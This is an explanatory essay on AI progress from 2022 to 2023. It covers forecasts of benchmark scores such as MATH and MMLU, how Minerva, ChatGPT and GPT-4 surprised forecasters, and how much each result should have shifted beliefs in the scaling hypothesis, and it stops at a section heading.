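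Some of PaLM's most striking results depended on chain-of-thought prompting, a technique Google researchers had published in January. The examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt give only questions and answers. In a chain-of-thought prompt, each example also shows the working, so the model writes out its own steps before it answers. Suppose a shop has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. A model that has to answer at once must do both sums while choosing a single token. If it first writes that 23 − 20 = 3, it can use the 3 in the next step. Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM's score on a set of primary-school word problems from 18% to 57%. Small models gained little or nothing, because they wrote fluent steps that were wrong. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way without examples in the prompt.

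Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages that contained mathematics. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, puts the total at 26 billion tokens in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Google also had the model write out its steps, solve each problem many times and submit the most common answer. Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, a set of problems from competitions for strong high-school students, up from a previous best published score of about 7%.

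"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" found in 2021 that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that scale would not bring substantial progress without better algorithms. This was partly right. PaLM scored only 8.8% despite its size. The extra mathematical text and the written steps raised the score to 33.6%, and taking the most common of many sampled answers added the rest. But none of these changes required a new kind of model. Scaling already involved training on more text, and sampling many answers is an early form of test-time compute, the computing power a developer spends while a model answers.

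### A surprise measured in bits

Expectations for these results were unusually well recorded. In the summer of 2021 Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. Between 60 and 70 people made forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and each gave a full probability distribution.

| Benchmark | Central forecast for June 2022 | Result |
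|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both above the forecasters' 90% intervals. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, reports that the forecasters had thought any model was extremely unlikely to pass even 20% on MATH. They were not especially pessimistic, since Steinhardt had found their MATH forecasts surprisingly bold when he first saw them, and they overestimated progress on the altered images.

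The surprise of a result in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability someone gave it beforehand. A 90% interval normally leaves a 5% probability above it, so each of the two results was a surprise of at least 4.3 bits. The 50% score on MATH was so far above the interval that 1% is a more realistic probability, which makes the surprise 6.6 bits. The two surprises can't simply be added, because Chinchilla's MMLU score was published three months before Minerva and should already have led people to expect a higher score on MATH.

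A result can also be very surprising without being strong evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to the scaling and plateau hypotheses, and thinks a result like Minerva's has a 1.25% chance if scaling is right and a 0.75% chance if plateau is right. The forecaster's overall probability for the result is 1%, so seeing it is a surprise of 6.6 bits. But the likelihood ratio is only 1.7, which is 0.7 bits of evidence for scaling.

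The hypothesis that the forecast was poor accounts for much of the rest of the surprise. Suppose the forecaster had admitted a 20% chance that their distribution was far too narrow, and that a wider one would have given Minerva's score a 10% chance. The score's overall probability would then have been 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8%, and after seeing it the forecaster should be 71% sure that the distribution was too narrow.

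This was reasonable to suspect because Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, and the prizes were small, averaging about $80 per person for each benchmark over all four years. Steinhardt therefore looked at a separate forecast he had bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group with an excellent record. Samotsvety's software had no such limit, yet Minerva's score was at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. So the limits on Hypermind cannot explain the whole error on MATH, though they may explain the smaller error on MMLU.

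Google released Minerva on 30 June, the day the forecasts came due. If Google had released it a day later, the best published score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been too optimistic. A forecast of the best score on a given day depends heavily on a few release dates, and forecasters should have given their forecasts a long upper tail to allow for that.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for the following June, and the eventual MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution. Superforecasters, who have strong general forecasting records, did worse in another tournament that month. Their first-round forecasts for 2024 put the 95th percentile for MATH at 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt suggests that they had missed Minerva's result.

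### Forecasters who moved before ChatGPT

In August 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a large revision of her forecast for transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her influential 2020 report had estimated when developers could afford to train such AI, and compared the computing power needed with that of the human brain. Her median in 2020 was 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036. In 2022 her median was about 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036. She calculated the likelihood ratio herself as (0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85), or about 3.

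Most of this came from her rethinking the question. Most importantly, she had been picturing AI that could do almost any scientist's job, and now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. That also made it less necessary for a model to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, a requirement that had added a lot to the computing power in her estimate. She also accounted for early profits attracting more investment, and corrected an error that had overstated the price of computing power in 2020 almost tenfold.

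Recent results came near the end of her list. Deep learning could have stalled in those two years but didn't. This changed her view little, because she had already given an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would work if scaled far enough. She also counted the surprising benchmark scores as a reason for shorter timelines, but was unsure how much weight to give them.

Chinchilla moved Cotra the other way, toward a later date for transformative AI. Her method fixed the size of the model by analogy with the brain and then estimated how much text a model of that size needs. Chinchilla's formula raised that amount, and with it the computing power needed for training. A commenter objected that a way to reach a given loss with less computing power can only bring AI closer, since anyone can still use the old recipe. Both inferences are valid, but the first holds the size of the model fixed and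 the second holds its loss fixed. The objection seems the stronger of the two, because nobody knows that AI needs a brain-sized number of parameters, whereas Chinchilla certainly got more out of the same computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later found that Cotra's original model had gone badly wrong on this kind of progress. The model assumed that better algorithms would add 30% a year to what a given amount of computing power could do, and the real figure was about 200%.

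Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgement in both directions. She thought she might be revising her timelines too slowly, because a big change would make her earlier report look bad. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years nearly all the criticism she heard had been that her timelines were too long.

The forecaster Eli Lifland moved by a similar amount that summer. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) he raised his probability of transformative AI by 2036 from about 10% to about 20%, a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and brought his median forward from about 2060 to about 2050. He attributed more of the change to a specific result, the scores on the MATH benchmark. He had badly underestimated them, partly because he had not looked at how quickly scores on other new language benchmarks had risen, and the error made him trust his scepticism about scaling less. But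 he called his method of turning a benchmark surprise into a date "very brittle", since he had no clear model of which abilities were still missing.

Forecasters on Metaculus had also brought forward their date for general AI that spring. Many researchers had not caught up even with earlier progress. Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* that the typical expert in a survey that summer did not expect AI to be able to write simple sorting programs until 2025, although it had been able to since 2021.

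### How much the run should have changed beliefs

The informed reader in this table knows GPT-3 well, has tried the early tuned models and has seen the 2021 forecasts. As before, the probabilities are illustrative.

| Observation | If scaling is right | If plateau is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed reader: gains continue through Chinchilla and PaLM | 90% | 72% | 1.25 |
| Informed reader: light tuning makes GPT-3 much more useful | 88% | 80% | 1.1 |
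| Informed reader: 50% on MATH by June 2022 | 10% | 6% | 1.7 |
| Informed reader: all three | 7.9% | 3.5% | 2.3 |
| Newcomer: systems like these by mid-2022 | 35% | 5% | 7 |

The third row uses higher probabilities than Hypermind's forecasters gave, because a careful reader would have allowed for their narrow distributions. The ratio is fairly modest because Google designed Minerva for technical problems, and a method can do very well on competition mathematics but level off before it is broadly useful.

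A combined ratio of 2.3 is 1.2 bits of evidence, about as much as GPT-3 and the scaling law paper carried together. It would raise a reader's probability from 71% after those two papers to 85%. The ratio is close to Lifland's and below Cotra's, but it may be slightly too high, since both of theirs also counted the results of further thought. Adoption, if anything, was evidence in the other direction. Cotra wrote that she was surprised not to have seen more vigorous commercial use of language models, and took this as a small reason to expect slower progress. Including that at a ratio of 0.9 would lower the total to about 2.

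Hardly any newcomers could have made the larger change in the last row, because Google did not let the public use PaLM or Minerva, and the AI that people encountered in daily life was far weaker. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written that year, described the gap between PaLM and the chatbot in an Alexa speaker as vast, and criticized people for still judging the field by poor free translations and video captions.

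For the informed reader, these results were stronger evidence about capability than ChatGPT was. ChatGPT could have matched them only if such a chatbot had been more than twice as probable under the scaling hypothesis as under the plateau hypothesis, and by November 2022 both hypotheses made one very likely. OpenAI had published the tuning method and had been selling tuned models for months, and chat already made up 8.4% of the API prompts that Ouyang and colleagues had sorted by use. Minerva's score on MATH has a larger likelihood ratio by itself than ChatGPT does.

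A better argument that ChatGPT carried new evidence is that using a model reveals things benchmark scores don't, as the API samples had shown in 2020. Anyone could question ChatGPT for an hour, but nobody outside Google could check what PaLM was like in an ordinary conversation. ChatGPT therefore gave newcomers evidence they couldn't get from a paper, though informed readers had been able to question OpenAI's tuned models in the same way since the beta.

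## ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022, free to anyone with an account. Its staff did not expect much. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Two months after the launch, tens of millions of people had used it, and Google was rewriting its AI plans in response. Informed readers learned little from ChatGPT about what AI could do, but the demand for it surprised almost everyone, including the people who had built it.

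### How OpenAI built it

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT and said that it had used the same training methods. It started from a GPT-3.5 model, a successor to GPT-3 that had finished training in early 2022. The main change was in the data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, recast as dialogues.

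John Schulman, who led the project, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it grew out of his work on WebGPT, a research system that answered questions by searching the web. People who ask one question usually want to ask another, so his team decided that the next version should hold a conversation. Chat was also easier to train for, because most people have some idea of how a helpful robot should behave, whereas InstructGPT's trainers had the vaguer task of judging what counted as a helpful continuation of a text. The chat model therefore behaved more coherently, and it was also better at recognising what it didn't know.

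OpenAI nearly abandoned ChatGPT before releasing it. GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, and staff who had tried it could see only the faults of the older model behind ChatGPT. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalls that OpenAI had to pay its roughly 200 testers to use ChatGPT. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that testers weren't sure what to talk to it about, and that OpenAI turned for a while to specialist chatbots for professionals but lacked the right data for them. *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (Roose, 2023) reports that in mid-November an executive told staff to release "Chat with GPT-3.5" in two weeks.

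Accounts of why OpenAI released ChatGPT differ. Brockman says he wanted to test the company's servers on real users before GPT-4 arrived. Willison (2023) took from Roose's column that OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid being upstaged by other companies. Both could be true, and neither is evidence that anyone at OpenAI thought the model itself was a breakthrough.

### Whether the model was better

Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from the earlier models on standard benchmarks, and Leike added that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. OpenAI had some reason to play down the difference, since it had prepared for the release assuming that ChatGPT posed no new kind of risk. But *Chain-of-Thought Hub* (Fu, Ou and colleagues, 2023) collected scores that can be used to check its claim.

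| Model | Primary-school word problems | MMLU | 23 hard reasoning tasks | Programming problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (early 2022) | 55.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% | – |
| code-davinci-002 (2022) | 66.6% | 64.5% | 73.7% | 47.0% |
| text-davinci-003 (28 November 2022) | – | 64.6% | 70.7% | – |
| gpt-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | 74.9% | 67.3% | 70.1% | 48.1% |

The last row is the version of ChatGPT's model that OpenAI began selling to developers three months after the launch, so it may be slightly better than the original. It scored eight points higher than code-davinci-002, the untuned model it was developed from, on word problems, three higher on MMLU and nearly four lower on the reasoning tasks. On programming, it solved about two more problems out of 164. Fu and colleagues ran some of the tests themselves and took other scores from published papers, so a difference of two or three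 points may be due only to that mix of sources.

Schulman's claim holds up if the comparison is with the best model developers could already use. It holds up less well against text-davinci-002, the tuned model most developers would have picked for writing text, because the gap on word problems is almost twenty points. There had already been a clear improvement from the tuned version of GPT-3 to text-davinci-002. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (2023) found that the GPT-3.5 models were significantly better than the GPT-3 model on most tests of language understanding. Hardly anyone outside the industry noticed when OpenAI put the first GPT-3.5 model on sale.

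OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on the Monday of the week it released ChatGPT. It had made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning on good answers written by people and models, and it trained text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning, as VentureBeat reported at the time. Schulman thinks that adding a chat window to text-davinci-003 would have brought anyone "decently close" to ChatGPT. Text-davinci-003 wrote well and was good at poetry, but it was less accurate than ChatGPT and worse at recognising its limits.

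ChatGPT did improve in those last two respects. OpenAI's launch post compares how the two models handled a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then described what he might have thought of the country. OpenAI picked the example to make ChatGPT look good, but accepting a false premise was a familiar fault. WebGPT also tended to do it, and once concluded that a person can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

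### Usability as a capability

In the interview with Heaven, Leike also called it "amazing progress" that OpenAI had made the model do more of what people wanted, in a form they could easily use. Benchmark scores like those above measure what a model can do for an expert who has prepared a prompt with worked examples. Someone who types a plain question into code-davinci-002 gets much less out of it. Measured by what it did for an ordinary user, ChatGPT was far more capable than any earlier system.

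There is also a good argument that wide use uncovers abilities nobody has tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), chain-of-thought prompting raised text-davinci-002's score on primary-school word problems from 15.6% to 46.9%. Two-thirds of its measured skill appeared only when the prompt changed, and millions of users will try more kinds of prompt than any research team. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told Kahn that the company did not know programming would be one of the most popular uses of GPT-3 until it saw people doing it. The company had also expected people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation, but found that the most common abuse was advertising spam.

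For the informed reader, though, this changes the estimate only slightly, because developers were going to make these models easier to use under either hypothesis. Most of the early discoveries weren't new either. On the first day, people had ChatGPT debug code, devise a cookie recipe and write a scene for *Seinfeld*, but users of GPT-3 and its relatives had been posting similar things since 2020. Wide use also exposed weaknesses. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT's answers because so many were plausible but wrong. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2023 that such systems look incredible in the first demonstration, but that people can see the weaknesses by the hundredth.

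The improvement in accuracy is better evidence. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus held that invented facts were a fundamental problem with language models, and that fixing it would need a radically different design. Schulman says he became excited during development when he realised that fairly simple training could reduce the problem, though not remove it. This reduction counts a little against one reason for expecting a plateau.

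### The chatbots that changed few minds

Google had described its chatbot LaMDA in 2021. Schulman remembers the examples in Google's papers as entertainment, with the model playing a character, and nothing like a program that could help him rewrite code. Google kept LaMDA from general release because it feared that misuse would hurt its reputation. LaMDA made headlines in June 2022, when a Google engineer said it was sentient, but readers could not talk to it and judge for themselves.

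Meta had already opened two language models to the public before ChatGPT. BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022, was free for anyone in the United States to talk to, and it soon became known for dull and occasionally offensive replies. Galactica, a model for writing about science, went online in mid-November. Users quickly got it to produce confident nonsense in the style of a research paper, and Meta withdrew the public version after three days. OpenAI had released its own forerunner to ChatGPT, WebGPT, mostly as a research paper.

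ChatGPT was the first free chatbot to combine a strong model with few enough embarrassing failures that OpenAI could keep it online. Neither a free chatbot nor access to a capable model had been enough to change many minds. BlenderBot was a free chatbot, and by late 2021 anyone in a supported country could open an OpenAI account, get some free credit and type requests to GPT-3 on a web page.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in the same week as ChatGPT and which was nearly as good. One news report had the headline *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*, and the general public paid no attention. Most of the difference in reception must therefore come from ChatGPT's free chat page and more polished conversational style, with some allowance for luck, since nobody can predict very well which product people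 will tell their friends about.

No customer had already built such a page, which is a little odd. Altman has said that he expected one to, and that OpenAI kept telling developers that people would want to talk to these models. But for a long time OpenAI's rules prohibited many kinds of chatbot, so the company was partly responsible for the lack of one.

### The demand

Some OpenAI employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Altman said the following January that he would have expected about a tenth as much of everything.

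Later figures are less certain. Two people who had seen the numbers told Roose that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day after two months. The more famous figure of 100 million is based on data from SimilarWeb, which estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison thought the lower figure was much more reliable, and he was probably right, because it came from people with access to the real data. Even 30 million was remarkable. Roose points out that Instagram took nearly a year to reach 10 million, though that comparison favors ChatGPT, since Instagram began as an iPhone app in 2010 and isn't much use until your friends join.

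These numbers also mix people who tried ChatGPT once with people who came to rely on it. Digital Trends cites a survey in which only 14% of respondents had tried it, and reports that use fell for a while in 2023 and that Threads, Meta's social network, broke ChatGPT's growth record within months. In January 2023 an informed reader could not rule out a fad, but it turned out not to be one. Brockman was talking of a billion users by 2026.

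Google reportedly declared a "code red" in December. Kahn, citing the New York Times, writes that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, held meetings to redefine the company's AI strategy, and that Google planned some 20 new AI products and would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. It released a chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. This was important news for anyone who had believed, as Branwen did in 2020, that Google could scale these models but lacked the will to.

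In January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment in OpenAI of up to $10 billion, on top of the $3 billion it had already put in. OpenAI's existing business did little to justify this. According to the documents Kahn saw, the company had projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a loss of about $545 million, with most of its spending on computing and data. It now forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. Investors were reportedly valuing it at $29 billion, about twice its 2021 valuation.

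ChatGPT did not cause all of this investment. In September, the venture capital firm Sequoia had predicted that AI of this kind could generate trillions of dollars, and in October the press had reported talks between Microsoft and OpenAI. An informed reader should count as new evidence only the money beyond what those reports already implied.

### What demand does to a timeline forecast

Money can bring a forecast forward even for someone who learned nothing at all about the abilities of AI, because it buys computing power. Suppose a forecaster in November 2022 thinks that some level of AI requires 10,000 times as much computing power as the largest training run so far, and expects the largest run to triple in size every year. The wait is then

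log(10,000) / log(3) = 8.4 years

If competition for customers raises growth from threefold to fourfold a year, the wait becomes log(10,000) / log(4), or 6.6 years. The expected date is almost two years earlier, although the forecaster's view of the problem's difficulty has not changed. A forecaster who thinks the faster growth is only 50% likely should make the expected date about eleven months earlier.

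It was hard to say at the time how much demand for ChatGPT raised that growth, because serving users also takes computing power. Forbes' *THE AI ERA BEGINS RIGHT NOW* (2023) reports that OpenAI moved some of ChatGPT's load on to its training supercomputer and gave lower priority to long-term work on models such as GPT-4. The effect lasted beyond those first weeks. Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024) argues that demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4 probably far exceeded what developers had planned for, and that this led them to train smaller models on more text. He estimates that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, had about 200 billion parameters, against 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Training can use more computing power even as models shrink, so this does not show that scaling had stopped, but a forecaster should not have assumed that every new dollar would go into a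 bigger training run. More money also could not do much about the shortage of text that Chinchilla had pointed to.

ChatGPT was clearly evidence for faster progress. In August 2022 Cotra had counted the weak commercial use of language models as a small reason to expect slower progress, and by January 2023 that reason no longer applied.

### Numbers and feelings in December 2022

That December, people who already followed AI forecasting discussed online how ChatGPT had affected their timelines. One said their date for general AI had barely changed, but they now expected narrower systems to disrupt schools and other institutions sooner. Another had not moved their estimate much because they had already seen other language models, but said short timelines had begun to "feel a lot more real" now that the capabilities were so obvious. A third thought nearly everything ChatGPT did had been possible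 with GPT-3 and some extra effort. Someone who had tested text-davinci-003 on trivia questions replied that it was a bit better than its predecessor, so the interface might not be the only change.

A few volunteers on one forum don't represent informed opinion, and many AI researchers changed their views much more over the following year, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. But the volunteers' answers are close to how someone who had already used the earlier models should update under Bayes' rule. The first commenter changed their mind about AI's effects on society, for which adoption is the relevant evidence. The second described salience, like the commenter in 2020 whose gut feeling had changed because of GPT-3.

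### How much ChatGPT should have changed beliefs

The table gives illustrative probabilities for capability and adoption separately. The informed reader is someone who has used text-davinci-002 and read the 2022 papers. The adoption rows cover the period up to the end of January 2023.

| Observation | If scaling is right | If plateau is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed reader: a chatbot this able by the end of 2022 | 97% | 93% | 1.04 |
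| Informed reader: light training makes it noticeably more reliable | 85% | 80% | 1.06 |
| Informed reader: both capability results | 82% | 74% | 1.1 |
| Informed reader: demand and investment on this scale | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Newcomer: a chatbot this able by the end of 2022 | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Newcomer: demand and investment on this scale, given the chatbot | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |

An informed reader who was 85% confident in the scaling hypothesis after the results of early 2022 would move to 86% on ChatGPT's capability alone, and to 90% after also counting its adoption. Demand on this scale had looked unlikely under either hypothesis, so it was a surprise of almost three bits but only about 0.6 bits of evidence. The likelihood ratio for adoption is above 1 mainly because the heavy investment it prompted makes the scaling hypothesis's deadline easier to meet. Someone who thinks Microsoft and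 Google would have spent the money anyway would put the ratio closer to 1.

A newcomer who starts at 20% reaches 67% based on capability alone, as in the hypothetical example at the start, and 75% with adoption included. These results depend heavily on the 5% in the fifth row. If the newcomer instead thought such a chatbot had a 10% chance of existing by then, assuming the methods were about to level off, the ratio would be 4 and the newcomer would reach 50% before considering adoption, which is still a large change.

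By these estimates, an informed reader could reasonably have brought a timeline forward by a year or so because of ChatGPT, but not gone from 50% to 80% confidence in the scaling hypothesis. That change requires a likelihood ratio of 4. The model's abilities account for a factor of only 1.1, so demand on this scale would have had to be more than three times as probable under the scaling hypothesis as under the plateau hypothesis.

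## GPT-4, March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. It was a clear improvement on ChatGPT, and people had been forecasting it for months. OpenAI had predicted part of its performance from much smaller models, and outsiders had published estimates of its benchmark scores. Its average scores only mildly surprised the best of these forecasters. Particular skills were much harder to predict, and researchers still disagree about whether better measurement would have helped.

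OpenAI built GPT-4 with the same basic design and training stages as ChatGPT, though GPT-4 also accepts images. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) leaves out the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Outsiders therefore couldn't check directly whether GPT-4 followed the trend of earlier models.

### What OpenAI predicted

A training run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings. OpenAI therefore developed training methods that behave the same way in small models as in large ones. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, it fitted a curve to the final losses of small models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power:

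L(C) = aC^b + c

This is the 2020 power law plus a constant, c, which plays the same role as E in the Chinchilla formula. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. The curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately.

OpenAI also wanted to predict something closer to a useful skill, and chose HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program. Averaged over many problems, the logarithm of the pass rate also followed a power law:

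−mean log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose a small model typically solves a problem on 5% of its attempts. The negative natural logarithm of 0.05 is 3.0. If every tenfold increase in computing power cuts that number by 30%, a thousandfold increase brings it down to 1.03, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 36%. The logarithm falls by the same proportion with each tenfold increase, though someone looking only at the pass rates might call the change a leap.

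OpenAI recorded its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training ended, basing them on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows the third-easiest group, for which the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI reported that its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

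This method can't forecast a skill that small models lack entirely, because it only works on problems that every model solves at least once in many attempts. OpenAI also decided which predictions to publish after it knew the results. Even so, the curve held over a thousandfold increase in computing power, which is impressive.

OpenAI gave performance on a task called Hindsight Neglect as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict. In this task, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when the outcome suggests the opposite. The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, an earlier contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models had become less accurate on it as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline.

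### Exams and benchmarks

The last column of this table gives the best earlier result by any system, including systems built or trained for that one test.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% | 75.2% |
| Common sense about everyday events | 85.5% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 81.6% | 87.5% | 85.1% |
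| Primary-school word problems | 57.1% | 92.0% | 87.3% |
| Programming problems (HumanEval) | 48.1% | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| Reading comprehension | 64.1 | 80.9 | 88.4 |

An informed reader would compare GPT-4 with the last column, where its lead is much smaller. Other researchers had already raised GPT-3.5 to 65.8% on HumanEval with a separate method for choosing among its programs. The result on word problems is also less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pre-training. Neither problem applies to MMLU, where GPT-4 beat the previous record by 11 points.

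OpenAI also gave GPT-4 many exams written for people. On the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the score rose from about the 40th percentile with GPT-3.5 to the 88th with GPT-4. On the semifinal of a biology olympiad, it rose from about the 32nd percentile to at least the 99th. In Advanced Placement (AP) calculus, a high-school exam graded from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5 got a 1 and GPT-4 got a 4.

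Other results hardly changed. Both models got a 2 on each AP English exam and the same writing score on the GRE, the test for graduate school. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard programming puzzles and ranked in the bottom 5% of competitors on a programming contest site. On one high-school mathematics contest, it scored 30 out of 150, down from the earlier model's 36 and equal to the average score from random guessing.

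Two other findings matter for the scaling hypothesis. GPT-4 did as well on multiple-choice exam questions before its tuning with human ratings as after it, so the knowledge came from pre-training. On 5,214 prompts from users, raters preferred GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time. In 2022, raters had preferred the tuned GPT-3 to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. The comparison is loose because the prompts and raters were different, but for everyday requests, GPT-4 may well have been a smaller improvement over GPT-3.5 than instruction tuning had been over the original GPT-3.

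### The bar exam

The most famous result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 and GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI put these scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles, and newspapers and legal scholars widely repeated the 90th-percentile figure.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for the 90th-percentile figure in OpenAI's report. The exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. The figure roughly matches an unofficial conversion based on the February exam in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 284 first-time candidates and 426 repeat candidates. Martínez compared GPT-4 with three more suitable groups.

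| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who took a July exam | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

The second and third rows are estimates that assume scores follow a normal distribution. Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score of 158 out of 200, but found problems with how the original testers had graded the essays, so the essay score of 140 is less certain.

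The correction lowers GPT-4's rank among lawyers far more than it weakens the evidence about AI progress. An informed reader was forecasting a score rather than a rank, and the rise from 213 to 298 is a separate matter from the doubts about the essays. Percentiles also exaggerate this kind of improvement. Most candidates score near the middle, so a model whose score rises steadily overtakes most of them quickly. There were also earlier signs of progress. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022) found that GPT-3.5 did much better on the multiple-choice part than the 25% expected from guessing, though it did not yet pass.

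### Forecasts from outside OpenAI

The forecasts that Steinhardt commissioned on Hypermind in 2021 also covered June 2023, with a central forecast of 21% for MATH. The actual record was 69.6%, which OpenAI reached by training GPT-4 further. By the summer of 2022, Hypermind's forecasters had seen Minerva's result and raised their median for MATH to 64.1%, so 69.6% fell within their range. They had learned much less about MMLU, where their median was 72.5% and GPT-4's 86.4% was far outside their distribution.

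Steinhardt did much better with an hour's work by his research group. For *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, published in July 2022, he first counted six leading language models since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such models arrive at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. He then noticed that the MMLU record, Chinchilla's 67.5%, understated what existing methods could do, because Minerva scored 20 points higher than Chinchilla on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up a third of the test. A model with the strengths of both would score about 74%. He also extended the historical rate of progress, reduced by a quarter, which added another 10.8 points within a year.

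Steinhardt's final median was 82%, and he gave a one-in-four chance to a score above 89%. GPT-4's score was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The median on Metaculus was 83%, according to a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Steinhardt had expected general scaling to be the main source of improvement, and in *AI forecasting two years in* he concluded that it was, since GPT-4 reached its score without chain-of-thought prompting or looking anything up.

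Other forecasters were less prepared. The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament had also estimated the best MMLU score for June 2024. By August 2023, Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts'.

In February 2023 the post *GPT-4 Predictions* used the scaling laws more directly. It estimated GPT-4's loss from guesses about the model's size, data and computing power, and assumed that benchmark scores rise in a straight line as loss falls. According to *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, the forecast also assumed no significant advances in algorithms. It predicted an MMLU score of about 79%, only seven points too low. One reader objected that errors are a better measure near the top of the scale. By that measure the forecast was much worse, implying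 about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave.

The comment that reported the Metaculus median also suggests an even simpler method, plotting the share of wrong answers on MMLU against training compute. RoBERTa, a 2019 model, got 72.1% wrong with 1.3 × 10²¹ calculations, and GPT-3.5 got 30% wrong with 3.1 × 10²³. A power law through these two points predicts 15.8% wrong at the commenter's estimate of GPT-4's compute, 1.7 × 10²⁵, or a score of 84%, which is very close to GPT-4's actual score. But the compute figure used for GPT-3.5 is really GPT-3's, and GPT-3 got 56.1% wrong. With GPT-3's error rate instead, the same method predicts a score of only 53%, which shows that a trend line can look very accurate in hindsight if the forecaster was free to choose the points.

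Public hints from OpenAI were only partly reliable. Altman had said that GPT-4 would use much more computing power than GPT-3 but wouldn't be much larger, and that it would handle only text. GPT-4 accepts images, and later estimates put it at about ten times GPT-3's size.

nostalgebraist, the critic of the GPT-3 paper, declined to give any numbers. In *gpt-4 prediction*, he called detailed forecasts of GPT-4's abilities "a form of gambling" and predicted instead that the model wouldn't be very useful. That was wrong, but his doubts about converting a loss into a list of abilities were reasonable, and other researchers shared them.

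### Predictable loss and surprising skills

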